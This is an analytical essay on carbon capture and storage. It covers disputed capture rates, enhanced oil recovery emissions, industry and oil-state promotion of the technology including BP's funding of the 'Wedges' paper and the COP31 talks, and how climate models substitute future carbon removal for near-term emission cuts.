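Critics and operators often give very different capture rates for the same plant. Petra Nova's owners report that it captured 92.4% of the CO2. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank critical of carbon capture and storage, estimates in *The ill-fated Petra Nova CCS project* that the rate was perhaps as low as 65–70%, and 55–58% once the project's own gas turbine is included.

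Much of the difference comes from which emissions each side counts. The owners' figure covers only the flue gas that went through the capture unit. It leaves out the CO2 released while the unit was down and the emissions from the gas turbine, which NRG installed so that the unit would not draw heat and power from the coal plant. The fuel figures in the owners' report imply that the turbine emitted roughly 1,200 tonnes of CO2 a day, about a quarter of what the unit captured at full capacity. Attributing all of that to carbon capture somewhat overstates its emissions, since more than half of the turbine's electricity went to the Texas grid and presumably replaced power from elsewhere.

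Neither figure covers the whole coal unit. Petra Nova treated only a little over a third of the unit's flue gas, so even capturing 90% of the CO2 in that gas would have cut the unit's emissions by only about a third. The useful measure for the climate is the drop in emissions from the whole operation, averaged over good and bad years. By that measure, the early coal projects did much worse than their headline rates.

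Capture rates also vary widely in other industries. Gabbatiss reproduces a 2023 IEEFA comparison in which the highest rates ranged from 17% at a steel plant to 80% in hydrogen production. Some of the low rates reflect a choice to capture only the cheapest streams. The research group Climate Analytics calculated that if future projects captured no more than about 50% and their fuel supply kept leaking a good deal of methane, a pathway that relies heavily on CCS would emit an extra 86 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2050, measured as CO2 equivalent. Under the same assumptions, the IEA's net-zero scenario, which has less CCS on fossil fuels, would emit an extra 16 billion tonnes.

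Those are large amounts beside a remaining 1.5 °C carbon budget of 130–150 billion tonnes. They are also close to a worst case, because they allow for no improvement on plants that were mostly the first of their kind. British guidelines now set a target of 95% capture. Boundary Dam's best year suggests that steady operation near the design rate is achievable, but no large power station has yet sustained this for a decade.

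### Why developers built so little

Defenders of CCS mostly blame governments. Capturing CO2 costs money and brings in nothing unless somebody pays for the CO2 or charges for emitting it. The IPCC concluded in its 2005 special report that without limits on emissions, CCS would have only small niches, such as oil recovery with cheap, nearly pure CO2. *Energy Technology Perspectives 2008* likewise projected little CCS beyond oil recovery unless governments made avoiding a tonne of CO2 worth about $50.

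Today's industry looks much like those forecasts for a world without strong climate policy. Fossil fuel processing supplies about 49 million of the roughly 62 million tonnes, and the main use is oil recovery. Norway, by contrast, has taxed CO2 from offshore oil and gas since 1991, and the operator of its Sleipner gas field has injected about a million tonnes of CO2 a year under the sea since 1996.

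The American audit partly supports this explanation. Officials and developers told the Government Accountability Office that falling gas prices and uncertainty about carbon markets had undermined the coal projects. Two of the three industrial projects that the department funded were built and still running in 2021, which suggests that the economics of coal were a large part of the problem. But the coal projects did not lack public money. The department rushed negotiations to spend stimulus funds quickly, and senior officials had staff bypass its cost controls. It spent nearly $472 million designing four plants that were never built, almost $300 million more than it had planned for that stage.

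The IEA told ProPublica that solar power succeeded partly because governments, especially China's, supported it well, and that CCS lacked similar support. That is true, but the support for solar also led to steep falls in its cost. A 2023 working paper from the University of Oxford, which Gabbatiss cites, found no evidence of similar cost reductions in CCS. One likely reason is that factories mass-produce solar panels, whereas engineers have to adapt each capture plant to its site. So better policy would probably have produced many more capture projects, but probably not a boom like solar's.

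The size of the shortfall matters more than its cause for step 3, because a plan that relies on capture also relies on governments to keep paying for it, and the record is evidence against both assumptions. The cause matters more for step 2, because governments that were unwilling to make emitters pay $50 a tonne for CO2 may also have been unwilling to close coal plants. If so, failed capture projects displaced less structural change than critics suppose.

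### Oil recovery, barrel by barrel

Carbon capture helps the incumbent most directly in enhanced oil recovery, because it lets the operator sell more oil. Whether this also raises emissions depends on how much CO2 stays underground and what the extra oil replaces.

A typical operation leaves about 82 kg of carbon (300 kg of CO2) underground for each barrel it produces. Burning that barrel releases about 117 kg of carbon, and extraction, transport and refining can bring the total to 155 kg. Each barrel therefore seems to put at least 35 kg more carbon into the air than the operator stores.

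That conclusion holds only if the barrel is a true addition to world supply. If another producer would otherwise have pumped it, much the same emissions would have happened anyway, and the stored carbon is a saving. (This assumes that the CO2 would otherwise have gone into the air.) Let *s* be the share of barrels that are additional and *E* the carbon that each one releases. The net change per barrel is then

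*s* × *E* − 82 kg.

Emissions rise only if *s* exceeds 82/*E*. This threshold is about 53% when *E* is 155 kg and about 70% when *E* is 117 kg.

The assumption about the CO2 is wrong for a good part of the industry. American companies have long drilled for CO2 in natural deposits and piped it to oil fields. That CO2 would have stayed underground anyway, so burying it again does not reduce emissions, and any additional oil raises them.

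The amount stored per barrel also varies. *Energy Technology Perspectives 2008* gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 tonnes of extra oil per tonne of CO2 injected, or roughly 270 to 1,360 kg of CO2 per barrel. Petra Nova sent 3.54 million tonnes of CO2 to its oil field by the end of 2019, and the field produced a little over 4.2 million barrels by this method. That is about 840 kg of CO2, or 230 kg of carbon, per barrel, which is more than the barrel would release. On those figures, the project lowered emissions even if every barrel was additional. But the figures probably overstate the benefit, because operators inject a great deal of CO2 before most of the oil arrives, and they leave out the gas turbine's emissions.

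Economists disagree about how much of the oil is additional. More oil on the market lowers the price slightly, so other producers pump somewhat less and consumers burn somewhat more. If the two responses are equally strong, half of each new barrel is additional. The additional share passes the 53% threshold only if consumers respond a little more strongly than other producers, and it passes 70% only if they respond more than twice as strongly. In a 2014 study of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. The IEA assumed an increase of about 0.2 barrels in a 2015 study of oil recovery.

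With the IEA's number, oil recovery using captured CO2 saves 51 to 59 kg of carbon a barrel. With Erickson and Lazarus's, it ranges from saving 12 kg to adding 11 kg, depending on *E*. Whether oil recovery cancels out the benefit of capture therefore depends on the assumptions used. It also depends on the OPEC oil cartel, because if its members cut output to defend the price, the new oil adds less to total supply.

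American tax law no longer favours plain storage over oil recovery. The 45Q tax credit pays companies for each tonne of captured CO2 they put underground. Under a 2022 law, the rate was up to $85 a tonne for storage alone and $60 for oil recovery. In July 2025 Congress raised the oil recovery rate to $85 for equipment that starts up after that date. At 300 kg of CO2 a barrel, this raises the credit from $18 to about $25 a barrel, on top of what the oil sells for. Because the credit is paid by the tonne, companies have a reason to leave more CO2 underground per barrel. But they have little reason to choose storage alone when oil recovery earns the same credit and also gives them oil to sell. ProPublica also reports that the monitoring rules are looser for oil recovery.

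Oil recovery with captured CO2 is still small in scale. At 300 kg of CO2 per barrel, 45 million tonnes a year would yield about 400,000 barrels a day, roughly 0.4% of world oil use.

### Capture-ready plants and the promise of later capture

Seven plants with carbon capture can't have done much to prolong coal power when thousands of coal-fired units have none. At Petra Nova, the coal unit ran independently of the capture unit and could stay open without it.

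Boundary Dam is a better example of equipment extending a plant's life. Canada's federal rules require old coal units to close unless they emit less than 420 tonnes of CO2 per gigawatt-hour, and a coal unit without capture emits more than twice that. SaskPower reported 405 tonnes for the Boundary Dam unit in the second quarter of 2026. Capture has probably kept the unit running past its closing date, but a gas plant emits about the same amount. The extra years have made little difference to the CO2 from generating electricity if SaskPower would otherwise have replaced the unit with gas, but nearly all of the remaining emissions are additional if it would have chosen wind. This is a single unit with an output of about 110 megawatts.

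Anyone who believes carbon capture has prolonged fossil fuel use on a large scale therefore has to show that the promise of capture did it. Lists of failed projects show that capture fell short, but not that anyone built a coal or gas plant, or kept one open, because they expected capture later.

"Capture-ready" plants come closest to such evidence. A developer leaves room for capture equipment, works out where the CO2 could go, and then opens the plant without capture. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap* recommended this as a cheap guard against lock-in, but stated that readiness cuts no emissions until somebody installs the equipment. European Union law has required developers of large new power plants to assess their readiness since 2009, and British permits also required them to set land aside.

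Very little capture has followed. One of the 20 proposals on the IEA's 2008 list was a Dutch plant at Eemshaven, which was to burn gas made from coal and biomass, with an option to capture the CO2. Its owner, Nuon, built it to burn natural gas and never took up the option. But an unused capture site isn't evidence that the promise of capture prolonged fossil fuel use unless the authorities would have refused the plant a permit without the site. That seems unlikely for gas plants in the 2010s, since most European governments wanted them anyway.

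In Britain, requiring carbon capture may even have worked against coal. From 2009 the government required new coal plants above 400 megawatts to capture part of their CO2 from the start and the rest once this became viable. The energy company E.ON shelved its plan to build new coal units at Kingsnorth, and nobody has built a large coal plant in Britain since. The recession and public protest also counted against Kingsnorth, so the capture rule was at most part of the reason. But requiring capture before a plant opens makes coal more expensive, while accepting a promise to add it later lets the plant go ahead at almost no extra cost.

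Saskatchewan, by contrast, intends to keep coal central to its electricity supply until it can build nuclear plants, according to the trade magazine Energy, Oil & Gas (2025), which cites Boundary Dam's capture record in the same article. Boundary Dam 3 is the only coal unit in the province with capture. Its record may have made the policy of keeping coal easier to defend, though the province also gives reasons unrelated to capture, such as its large coal reserves and security of supply.

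### Gas plants for data centres

Data centres need a great deal of steady power quickly, and some developers now propose to supply it from gas plants with carbon capture. Decarbonisation Technology (2026), a trade magazine, reports growing interest from utilities and investors but describes the projects as "still in early stages". Past expectations for such plants were too high. IPCC's *Carbon dioxide capture and storage*, part of the panel's 2007 assessment, assumed that 7% of gas plants in rich countries would have capture by 2030, but developers have so far built hardly any.

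Some of the deals commit to capture more firmly than others. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy power from a planned plant of about 400 megawatts in Decatur, Illinois, which should open around 2030. Its developer intends to capture around 90% of the CO2 and store it nearby. In January 2025 Chevron and two partners announced gas plants with up to ten times that capacity to power data centres, but said only that the design would leave room to add capture later, as with earlier capture-ready plants.

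Even a plant that captures CO2 from its first day can achieve a much smaller cut in emissions if its fuel supply leaks. Gabbatiss cites a study by the think tank Carbon Tracker of Net Zero Teesside, a gas plant with carbon capture that BP and Equinor are developing to supply Britain's public grid. According to the study, the plant could cut emissions, including those from its fuel supply, by about three-quarters compared with a gas plant without capture, but the cut might be only a quarter if it ran on imported gas with high upstream emissions. BP was also involved in a plan to make hydrogen from gas with carbon capture on Teesside, but it withdrew at the end of 2025, and the hydrogen site is now due to hold a data centre.

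## Why fossil fuel companies and oil-producing states backed carbon capture

Since so few plants have capture equipment, the charge that carbon capture has prolonged fossil fuel use on a large scale rests mainly on the promise of it. Some critics add that oil companies and oil-producing states made this promise in order to put off the end of fossil fuels. Their accusation combines three claims:

- Companies and states benefited from the prospect of carbon capture.
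- They promoted it with the intention of delaying the replacement of fossil fuels.
- Their promotion caused a delay that would not otherwise have happened.

A company can benefit from an idea it sincerely believes in, and it can intend a delay without causing one. Most of the documents that journalists and the US Congress have uncovered are evidence that companies benefited from carbon capture or intended a delay. Far fewer are evidence that the companies caused one.

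### BP and the "Wedges" paper

In 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, publicly accepted that human activity was changing the climate. Until then, the big oil companies had worked to cast doubt on this. Two years later Browne asked the company's chief scientist, Bernie Bulkin, to find American research programmes to support. According to a 2026 investigation by ProPublica and Drilled, a climate news outlet, Bulkin chose to fund carbon capture research and invited proposals from MIT, Stanford and Princeton. He saw little risk for BP, because even if the technology did nothing for the climate, it might help the company produce more oil and gas.

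In 2000, BP chose Princeton to host a new Carbon Mitigation Initiative under the physicist Robert Socolow and the ecologist Stephen Pacala. BP committed about $15 million over ten years, and Ford added $5 million. BP later renewed its funding three times and had given more than $56 million by 2025. Socolow already preferred remedies that didn't require giving up fossil fuels. He worried that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons and that wind, solar and hydropower would each cause environmental problems.

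The initiative's most famous product was a 2004 paper in *Science*, usually called "Wedges". Socolow and Pacala divided the emissions cuts needed to hold global emissions level for fifty years into equal slices, each growing from zero to a billion tonnes of carbon a year, or about 3.7 billion tonnes of CO2. (The investigation gives the unit as a billion tons of CO2, but the paper counted carbon.) They listed 15 ways to achieve a slice. Three used carbon capture, and eight involved conventional fossil fuels, burned more efficiently or with less pollution. Al Gore used the paper in his film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Bush administration featured it in a 2006 technology strategy, and researchers have cited it thousands of times.

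BP's staff commented on the work throughout. Most of the suggestions came from Chris Mottershead, Browne's climate adviser.

| Proposal from BP | Response from Socolow and Pacala |
|---|---|
| Call the slices "wedges" (Browne's suggestion) | Adopted, and used in the title |
| Make the tone punchier and less academic | Pacala rewrote the draft from scratch |
| Move a striking line to the top | Accepted; Gore later showed the line on screen |
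| Set emissions in the context of economic growth | Accepted |
| Brand the paper jointly with BP | Refused |
| Allow a more open-ended timetable for cutting emissions | Refused |
| Describe basic climate science as "provisional" | Refused |

Pacala also offered Mottershead co-authorship, but he declined. The paper's endnotes named BP and Ford as sponsors of the initiative and thanked Mottershead, but did not show how closely he had been involved.

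Socolow and Pacala call the investigation's criticism "without merit and in error" in The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’*, and say they expect to publish a formal response. They told the investigators that BP had no control over the paper's scientific content, and Pacala said they would have made the surviving changes anyway. They wanted governments to act at once, at a time when the Bush administration was concentrating on basic research and nobody could be sure wind and solar power would succeed. They also hoped to influence BP, and Pacala considers it a win that they encouraged the company to plan for climate change.

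The list of edits supports their defence of the science, since they refused changes that would have weakened the paper's substance and accepted ones that affected its presentation. Their defence of the process is weaker, because Princeton allows sponsors a short review before publication to protect confidential information and possible patents, and Mottershead's rewriting went far beyond that. Michael Oppenheimer, a close colleague at Princeton, doubts that the two would have given in to feedback they disagreed with, but calls Mottershead's persistent comments on the scientific ideas unacceptable.

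BP also had little need to change the findings, because it had chosen researchers whose views already suited it. Socolow agreed in an interview that the funding probably depended on his support for keeping fossil fuels. According to a renewal document for 2016–2020, the initiative's job from the outset was to "invent a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared". This is good evidence of what BP was paying for, but it doesn't mean the two scientists were insincere. Socolow also says the paper would probably never have been written without BP's money.

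The paper's most doubtful statement was that all 15 options were already in use on an industrial scale. Drilled and ProPublica found no expert who could recall a commercial power station with carbon capture at the time. Pacala replied that each component was in use and they only needed to be combined, but conceded that the wording was a "communications compromise". The paper did state that one slice of storage would require about 3,500 projects the size of Norway's Sleipner, but most people who met the idea in a film or a classroom probably never saw that number.

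### The 2005 special report on carbon capture

In 2001, governments at the UN climate talks in Marrakesh invited the IPCC to write a technical paper on storing carbon underground. The invitation was part of a decision on protecting developing countries, including oil exporters, from the side effects of climate policy. The IPCC first planned a workshop, then agreed in February 2003 to produce a full special report. *How a Secret Vote by U.N. Scientists Legitimized Carbon Capture* (Worth, Westervelt and Stone, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had pressed for a special report even though there was little evidence to assess. More than 100 scientists met in Oviedo, Spain, in spring 2005 to finish the text.

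The scientists' finding on leakage attracted the most attention. They judged that well-chosen and well-managed sites were very likely to keep more than 99% of the CO2 underground for 100 years, and likely to do so for 1,000 years. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "likely" for at least 66%.

Only three industrial-scale storage projects existed then: Sleipner, Weyburn in Canada and In Salah in Algeria. The oldest had run for nine years. The scientists therefore also relied on natural CO2 deposits that had stayed in place for very long periods, on the oil and gas industry's experience injecting gas, and on computer models. Worth and colleagues report that the scientists held a secret vote, and describe the result as an informed guess. One scientist told them that it wasn't the hard science anyone would prefer.

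Expert judgement is a reasonable way to answer a question about the next thousand years, if readers know it is judgement. *Managing uncertainties* (Narita, 2010) treats the compilation of the report as a case study in how the panel handles such problems. The main problem with carbon capture has been that companies built so few capture plants, rather than leakage, although the operators of In Salah did stop injecting in 2011 because they were worried about the rock above the store.

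The special report was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Government delegates negotiating its summary in Montreal in September 2005 agreed to state that, in most models, carbon capture spreads significantly only once emitting a tonne of CO2 costs about $25–30 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 24 September 2005*, 2005). Chile and New Zealand were uneasy about that price because some of the projects would last so long. Oil exporters got a report that made carbon capture respectable but tied it to a carbon price that most governments never introduced. Anyone who used the report to argue for waiting had to leave out that condition.

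### What "unabated" leaves room for

At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments agreed to speed up efforts to phase down "unabated" coal power, which roughly means coal burned without equipment to capture the CO2. Because of that qualifier, the agreement limits emissions from coal rather than coal use, so a government can keep its coal plants and comply by adding capture. It could also approve a new plant today and promise to add capture later.

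UN climate decisions don't define "unabated". The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions defines it in a footnote, under which abatement has to reduce emissions substantially over the fuel's whole life cycle. Its examples are capturing at least 90% of a power station's CO2 and stopping 50–80% of the methane that leaks from energy supply. By that standard the coal unit at Petra Nova was unabated, since its owners treated only about a third of the flue gas. But the footnote doesn't bind governments, so a minister could call the same unit abated without contradicting any UN decision.

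The distinction itself is sensible. A coal plant that really captures 95% of its CO2 does much less harm than one that captures none, and a rule that treated them alike would remove a reason to install capture equipment. An agreed minimum capture rate, with a deadline for having the equipment running, would keep that incentive and close most of the loophole.

At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments went further and agreed to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, without limiting that clause to "unabated" fuels. But the same decision kept the phrase "unabated coal power" and called for faster growth in carbon capture, particularly in industries whose emissions are hard to cut. Countries that wanted to close oil fields and countries that wanted to keep them could therefore both cite the decision in support of their position.

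### COP31 in Antalya

That compromise broke down in November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. Worth (2026), in *At a Doomed U.N. Conference, Saudi Arabia and Other Oil States Pushed*, reports that the 16 November draft of the main political text encouraged a transition away from fossil fuels and recommended expanding carbon capture to at least 500 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035, about eight times the present amount. By 19 November the drafters had deleted the reference to a transition and kept the capture target.

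The last draft, dated 22 November, still did not mention fossil fuels. Its goal for carbon capture was now "to achieve gigatonne scale globally by 2035", according to *New COP31 draft* (2026), a press release from 350.org, which campaigns against fossil fuels. 350.org called this a step forward because the drafters had dropped the specific target. But a gigatonne is a billion tonnes, so the vaguer goal was, if anything, twice as large as the earlier target.

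Negotiators from several continents told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had led the resistance to any wording about relying less on fossil fuels (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*). They also complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidents of the talks, while a negotiator from a small island state said that a promised meeting had been cancelled again. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text. COP31 was the first COP since 2009 to end without a political agreement, although delegates adopted many smaller decisions. Climate finance was also in dispute, and the draft left important questions about it open.

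About 700 carbon capture lobbyists registered for the conference, up from 531 a year earlier, and 45 of them could enter closed negotiating sessions. Worth takes these figures from the Center for International Environmental Law, which has not done a similar count for other technologies, so it is unclear whether this large presence was unusual.

In a post that Worth quotes, the climate scientist Michael Mann argued that this was the clearest demonstration yet of how moral hazard undermines carbon capture. The episode is good evidence that oil states prefer a target for capture to a commitment to use less oil. It is much weaker evidence that the prospect of capture caused the commitment to be dropped. Oil exporters have opposed such wording for decades, and the previous summit's main decision didn't name fossil fuels either, as Anderson (2026) points out in *COP31 Draft Deal Drops Fossil Fuels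 References*. Saudi Arabia also had a strong economic motive, since war-related pressure and a forecast 3.3% fall in GDP had reinforced its reliance on oil, according to CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026). The country would probably have fought the same wording if carbon capture had never been invented. The capture target didn't persuade the other side either, since more than 90 countries objected to the draft, according to Winters and Bittle (2026) in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*.

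### What companies said in private

Evidence of what oil companies believed has to come from inside the companies. In 2024 Democrats in the US Congress finished a nearly three-year investigation into what oil companies had told the public about climate change. The Democrats complained that the companies had handed over few documents and blacked out much of what they sent, so the published material may not be representative. Westervelt described the material on carbon capture in an article for Drilled and Vox that year.

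An ExxonMobil chart from 2018 shows that the company expected between 250 and 500 large carbon capture facilities by 2050, while a scenario published by Shell had more than 2,500. That same year, Exxon was sponsoring American public radio as a company that believed carbon capture was critical for lowering global emissions. In 2019 its executives told the makers of a children's video series to "de-emphasize" the idea that capturing carbon is difficult.

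The chart does not show that Exxon contradicted itself. Shell designed its scenario to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, not to forecast what would happen. Exxon could consistently believe that the world needed thousands of capture plants but would build only a few hundred. Even 250 would be more than three times the 75 projects running today. Exxon told Westervelt that one possible scenario from more than six years earlier did not represent its business outlook, and that its critics were ignoring the progress it had made. Still, a company that expected so little capture had good reason to think its advertising gave people a false impression.

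Former and current Exxon employees, speaking anonymously, told Westervelt that before 2018 the company had injected CO2 only for oil recovery. They said executives were surprised when an internal study found that permanent storage was possible. If that is right, Exxon at first expressed more confidence in public than its executives had, though the study then gave them better grounds for it.

Other documents show that oil companies organised to promote carbon capture. Shell assembled an "Alliance of Champions" for the technology, and BP worked with an industry group on what it called "CCS enabling narratives". These documents do not show that the companies disbelieved in carbon capture, since companies also promote many products they believe in.

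Some executives have openly welcomed carbon capture as a way to keep their industry going. In 2023 Vicki Hollub, chief executive of the American oil company Occidental, told an energy conference that direct air capture would help "preserve our industry over time". Mottershead made a similar point in 2004, after Socolow and Pacala had submitted their paper. He wrote to Socolow that the paper's target for atmospheric CO2 meant "around 50% of primary energy could still come from fossil fuels", which he considered the key part for politicians and business.

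These statements establish an intention to preserve the industry, which is different from an intention to delay emission cuts. Someone who expects capture to work can want both a large oil industry and a quick fall in emissions. To prove an intention to delay, a critic needs evidence that people promoted capture while expecting it to fail or arrive too late. Exxon's chart and the employees' testimony come closest, but they concern one company over a few years. BP appears to have made a low-cost investment in 2004 in an unproven technology that could benefit the company whether or not it worked.

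### A fix that companies don't have to build

*The political economy of technical fixes* (2017), by Nils Markusson and three colleagues, offers an explanation that depends much less on motive. It draws on the geographer David Harvey's argument that capitalism puts off its crises by moving investment to new places or tying it up in long-term projects. The paper argues that "clean fossil", meaning fossil fuels with carbon capture, can put off a crisis for the fossil fuel industry in a similar way. As long as people believe that carbon capture will let today's mines, pipelines and power stations keep their value, investors and governments have less reason to abandon them now, even if nobody builds the equipment. The paper adds that such a fix suits some political regimes better than others, which may help explain why governments that liked the idea of carbon capture were often unwilling to pay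 for it.

Promoting carbon capture costs far less than building it, so this account answers Lina Lefstad's objection that an industry with so much to gain would have built it at large scale by now. BP gave Princeton $56 million over 25 years, or a little over $2 million a year. That is about one dollar in every 100,000 of BP's 2005 oil and gas revenue, which was nearly $240 billion. Petra Nova's single capture unit cost roughly 18 times BP's total funding for Princeton.

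Companies invested little in carbon capture. BP announced more demonstration projects after "Wedges" appeared. But according to The Daily Princetonian, congressional Democrats concluded in 2024 that BP had used the Princeton research to advance policies such as carbon capture while "refusing to invest at scale". Exxon listed its own terminals and refineries where capture looked relatively easy, but according to Westervelt, it had not built capture at any of them by 2024.

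But companies also build little when nobody pays them to, so low investment doesn't prove that they backed carbon capture to delay structural change. They have captured CO2 where it earned money or saved tax. At its LaBarge gas plant in Wyoming, Exxon sold about half of the separated CO2 to oil fields, released about half into the air and permanently stored only around 3%, according to IEEFA. In 2023, the year after Congress raised the 45Q tax credit, Exxon bought Denbury, which had 1,300 miles of CO2 pipelines.

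Critics also risk making their theory impossible to refute if they count a capture plant as proof that the industry is prolonging itself and the absence of one as proof that the promise was enough. A better test is how companies react to policies that would get plants built. Oil companies lobbied for the higher tax credit, which they would have had no reason to seek if they wanted only the promise. But when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to make power stations capture their CO2, many oil companies and utilities objected that the technology was unproven, and Exxon asked the agency to lower the required capture rate to 75%. This behaviour fits a simpler explanation, that companies favour carbon capture when someone else pays for it and resist it when they would have to.

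That still supports the claim that companies benefited. They received public money and improved their reputations, and those that sold or used CO2 for oil recovery also got more oil. The benefit from the promise alone is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much stricter climate policy would have been without it.

### Did the promotion cause a delay?

Drilled's overview of the investigation claims that industry-funded research spread the belief that the world could solve climate change without drastic cuts in fossil fuels, and that this belief delayed emission cuts "by decades". The articles on BP and the special report trace how the idea spread through universities and government, but they don't estimate what emissions would have been without it.

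There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. President Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits, in 2001, three years before "Wedges" appeared. Oil companies had spent much of the 1990s attacking climate science, which was a more direct way to prevent policy. Wind and solar power were still expensive in the 2000s. Much of the growth in emissions since then has come from coal in China, where a fast-growing economy's need for cheap power surely mattered more than the paper.

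It is also unclear whether a different paper would have led to faster cuts. Socolow and Pacala told governments to start immediately. Two of their main scientific critics, Ken Caldeira and Marty Hoffert, thought most of the technologies were immature and that solving the problem would take a radical restructuring of the energy system and much more research. They may have been right about the scale of the task, but an administration that already preferred research to action could have used their argument to justify waiting.

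A smaller effect is easier to believe, and one decision shows how it might have happened. In 2007 Socolow told a Senate committee that carbon capture was "commercially mature" and that coal power should get tax credits only if the plants captured their CO2. The following year Congress created the 45Q credit but did not require coal plants to install capture. Politicians had accepted the promise without Socolow's condition. A critic would still have to show that Congress might otherwise have restricted coal, which it was not close to doing in 2008.

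## How climate models trade emission cuts now for carbon removal later

Politicians can promise future carbon removal without saying how much or when, but researchers who model climate policy have to specify both. Many use integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy and climate that calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target. When modellers make carbon removal available, the cheapest route usually has smaller emission cuts over the next few decades. Modellers can measure this displacement, which is step 2 of the delay argument, by running the model with and without removal. It is much harder to find out whether governments make the same trade.

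### How a model finds the cheapest route

A typical run has four steps:

1. The modeller estimates how much heating, transport, steel and so on people will want in each future year, based on forecasts of population and economic growth.
2. The modeller lists the technologies that could supply these things, with their costs, their emissions and limits on how fast each can grow.
3. The modeller sets a target, often a carbon budget for the period to 2100.
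4. An algorithm searches for the mix of technologies that meets demand, respects the limits and has the lowest total cost over the whole period.

Many of these models have perfect foresight, so their choices for 2030 take account of what every technology will cost in 2070. The results also depend on which technologies a model includes. Bioenergy with carbon capture (BECCS) has been a common option for years, but direct air capture is still far from standard, according to *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*.

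In symbols, the algorithm minimises the sum over all years *t* of

*C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

while keeping total net emissions within the budget. *C*ₜ is the cost in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs shrink in the calculation. Economists discount because money invested today can grow and because people in the future will probably be richer. But the budget has no discount rate. A tonne removed in 2070 cancels a whole tonne emitted today, while a dollar spent in 2070 counts for only a fraction of a dollar. This makes late removal look cheap.

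Models can delay action so much that modellers add constraints to prevent it. In one scenario in *Techno-Economic Scenarios for Reaching Europe's Long-Term Climate Targets*, Solano and Drummond (2014) limited how fast emissions could fall each year. They wanted to prevent what they called unrealistic "backloading", in which almost all the investment comes in the last few years before 2050. They attributed it to discounting and the model's assumption that technologies keep getting cheaper.

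### A worked example

Suppose a planner can avoid a tonne of CO2 today for $150, or emit it and pay $300 to remove a tonne in 45 years. At an annual discount rate *r*, the present value of the removal cost is $300 / (1 + *r*)⁴⁵.

| Discount rate | Present value of removal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | Remove later |
| 2% | $123 | Remove later |
| 1% | $192 | Cut now |

Removing carbon later becomes cheaper than cutting emissions now at a discount rate above about 1.55%. At 5%, removal would have to cost more than about $1,350 a tonne for cutting now to be cheaper, so even someone very pessimistic about the cost of removal would wait.

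The 5% answer is defensible only if somebody sets money aside today. An investment of $33 at 5% would grow to about $300 in 45 years, enough to pay for the removal. But governments that postpone emission cuts don't normally open a fund for the purpose, so people in the 2070s would have to find the money themselves.

If unlimited removal were available at $300 a tonne, the algorithm, at a 5% discount rate, would make only the cuts that cost $33 or less today and postpone the rest. Real models limit how fast removal can grow, but the discount rate still has a large effect. In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019), Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues tested this effect with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% raised today's carbon price from $21 to $55 a tonne, cut the overshoot of the budget from 46% to 16%, and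 reduced the net removal needed over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. Emmerling and colleagues recommend lower rates than modellers usually choose, on grounds of fairness between generations.

### Adding a chance that removal fails

Suppose removal has a 20% chance of failing. If projects fail independently, the planner can order 1.25 tonnes for every tonne needed. At the 5% rate, this raises the present value of the cost from $33 to $42, and removal is still cheaper than cutting now. At 2%, the present value rises from $123 to $154, and cutting now becomes slightly cheaper.

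Ordering extra doesn't help if the technology fails as a whole. The planner then has to deal with the tonne in some other way, at a cost of *F* dollars in year 45. The expected present value of waiting is

(0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × *F*) / (1 + *r*)⁴⁵.

Cutting now is cheaper if the cost of failure, *F*, is more than about $630 at a 2% discount rate, or about $5,500 at 5%. The threshold rises with the discount rate because a higher rate shrinks the present value of both removal and failure costs. These thresholds don't apply if the planner must meet a target that becomes unreachable when removal fails. No amount of money can then make up for a failure, so the planner has to cut now even if failure is unlikely.

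### The same model with and without removal

Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, made this comparison with a single model, TIAM-Grantham, which represents the world's energy technologies in detail. They set a carbon budget of 800 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2018–2100, which gives a two-in-three chance of keeping warming in 2100 to about 1.75 °C. The removal options were BECCS, direct air capture and new forests. The table shows CO2 emissions in 2030, in billions of tonnes a year.

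| Discount rate | With removal | Without removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

Discounting widens the gap, but more than half of it remains at a discount rate of 1%. Lower rates would therefore reduce the trade of emission cuts now for removal later, but not end it. Some cuts are so expensive to make by 2030 that later removal is cheaper even when future costs are barely discounted.

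The cuts that carbon removal displaces in the model are drastic. At the 5% rate, fossil fuels supply 65% of the energy that consumers use in 2030 with removal and 37% without it. Without removal, people also demand 14% less transport, heating and other energy services than they would with no climate policy, and the cost of the transition peaks at 5–6% of GDP in the mid-2030s. Governments would probably not have done all this even if nobody had thought of carbon removal. In the model, removal displaces an ideal plan that is probably much stricter than the policy removal could displace in practice.

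The world is also well behind even the slower pathway. Annual CO2 emissions are now about 43 billion tonnes and would have to fall by a third in four years to reach 28.6 billion, the model's level with removal and a 5% discount rate. Governments have delayed cuts far more than the model's pathway would permit, so following the models too closely can't be the main reason for the delay.

Grant and colleagues then made removal uncertain. In this version, the algorithm has to select a path for the 2020s without information on whether removal will work, which it receives only after 2030. With a 20% chance that removal fails, the best level of emissions in 2030 is about 12 billion tonnes. That is 17 billion lower than when removal is certain to work, and almost the same as when no removal is available.

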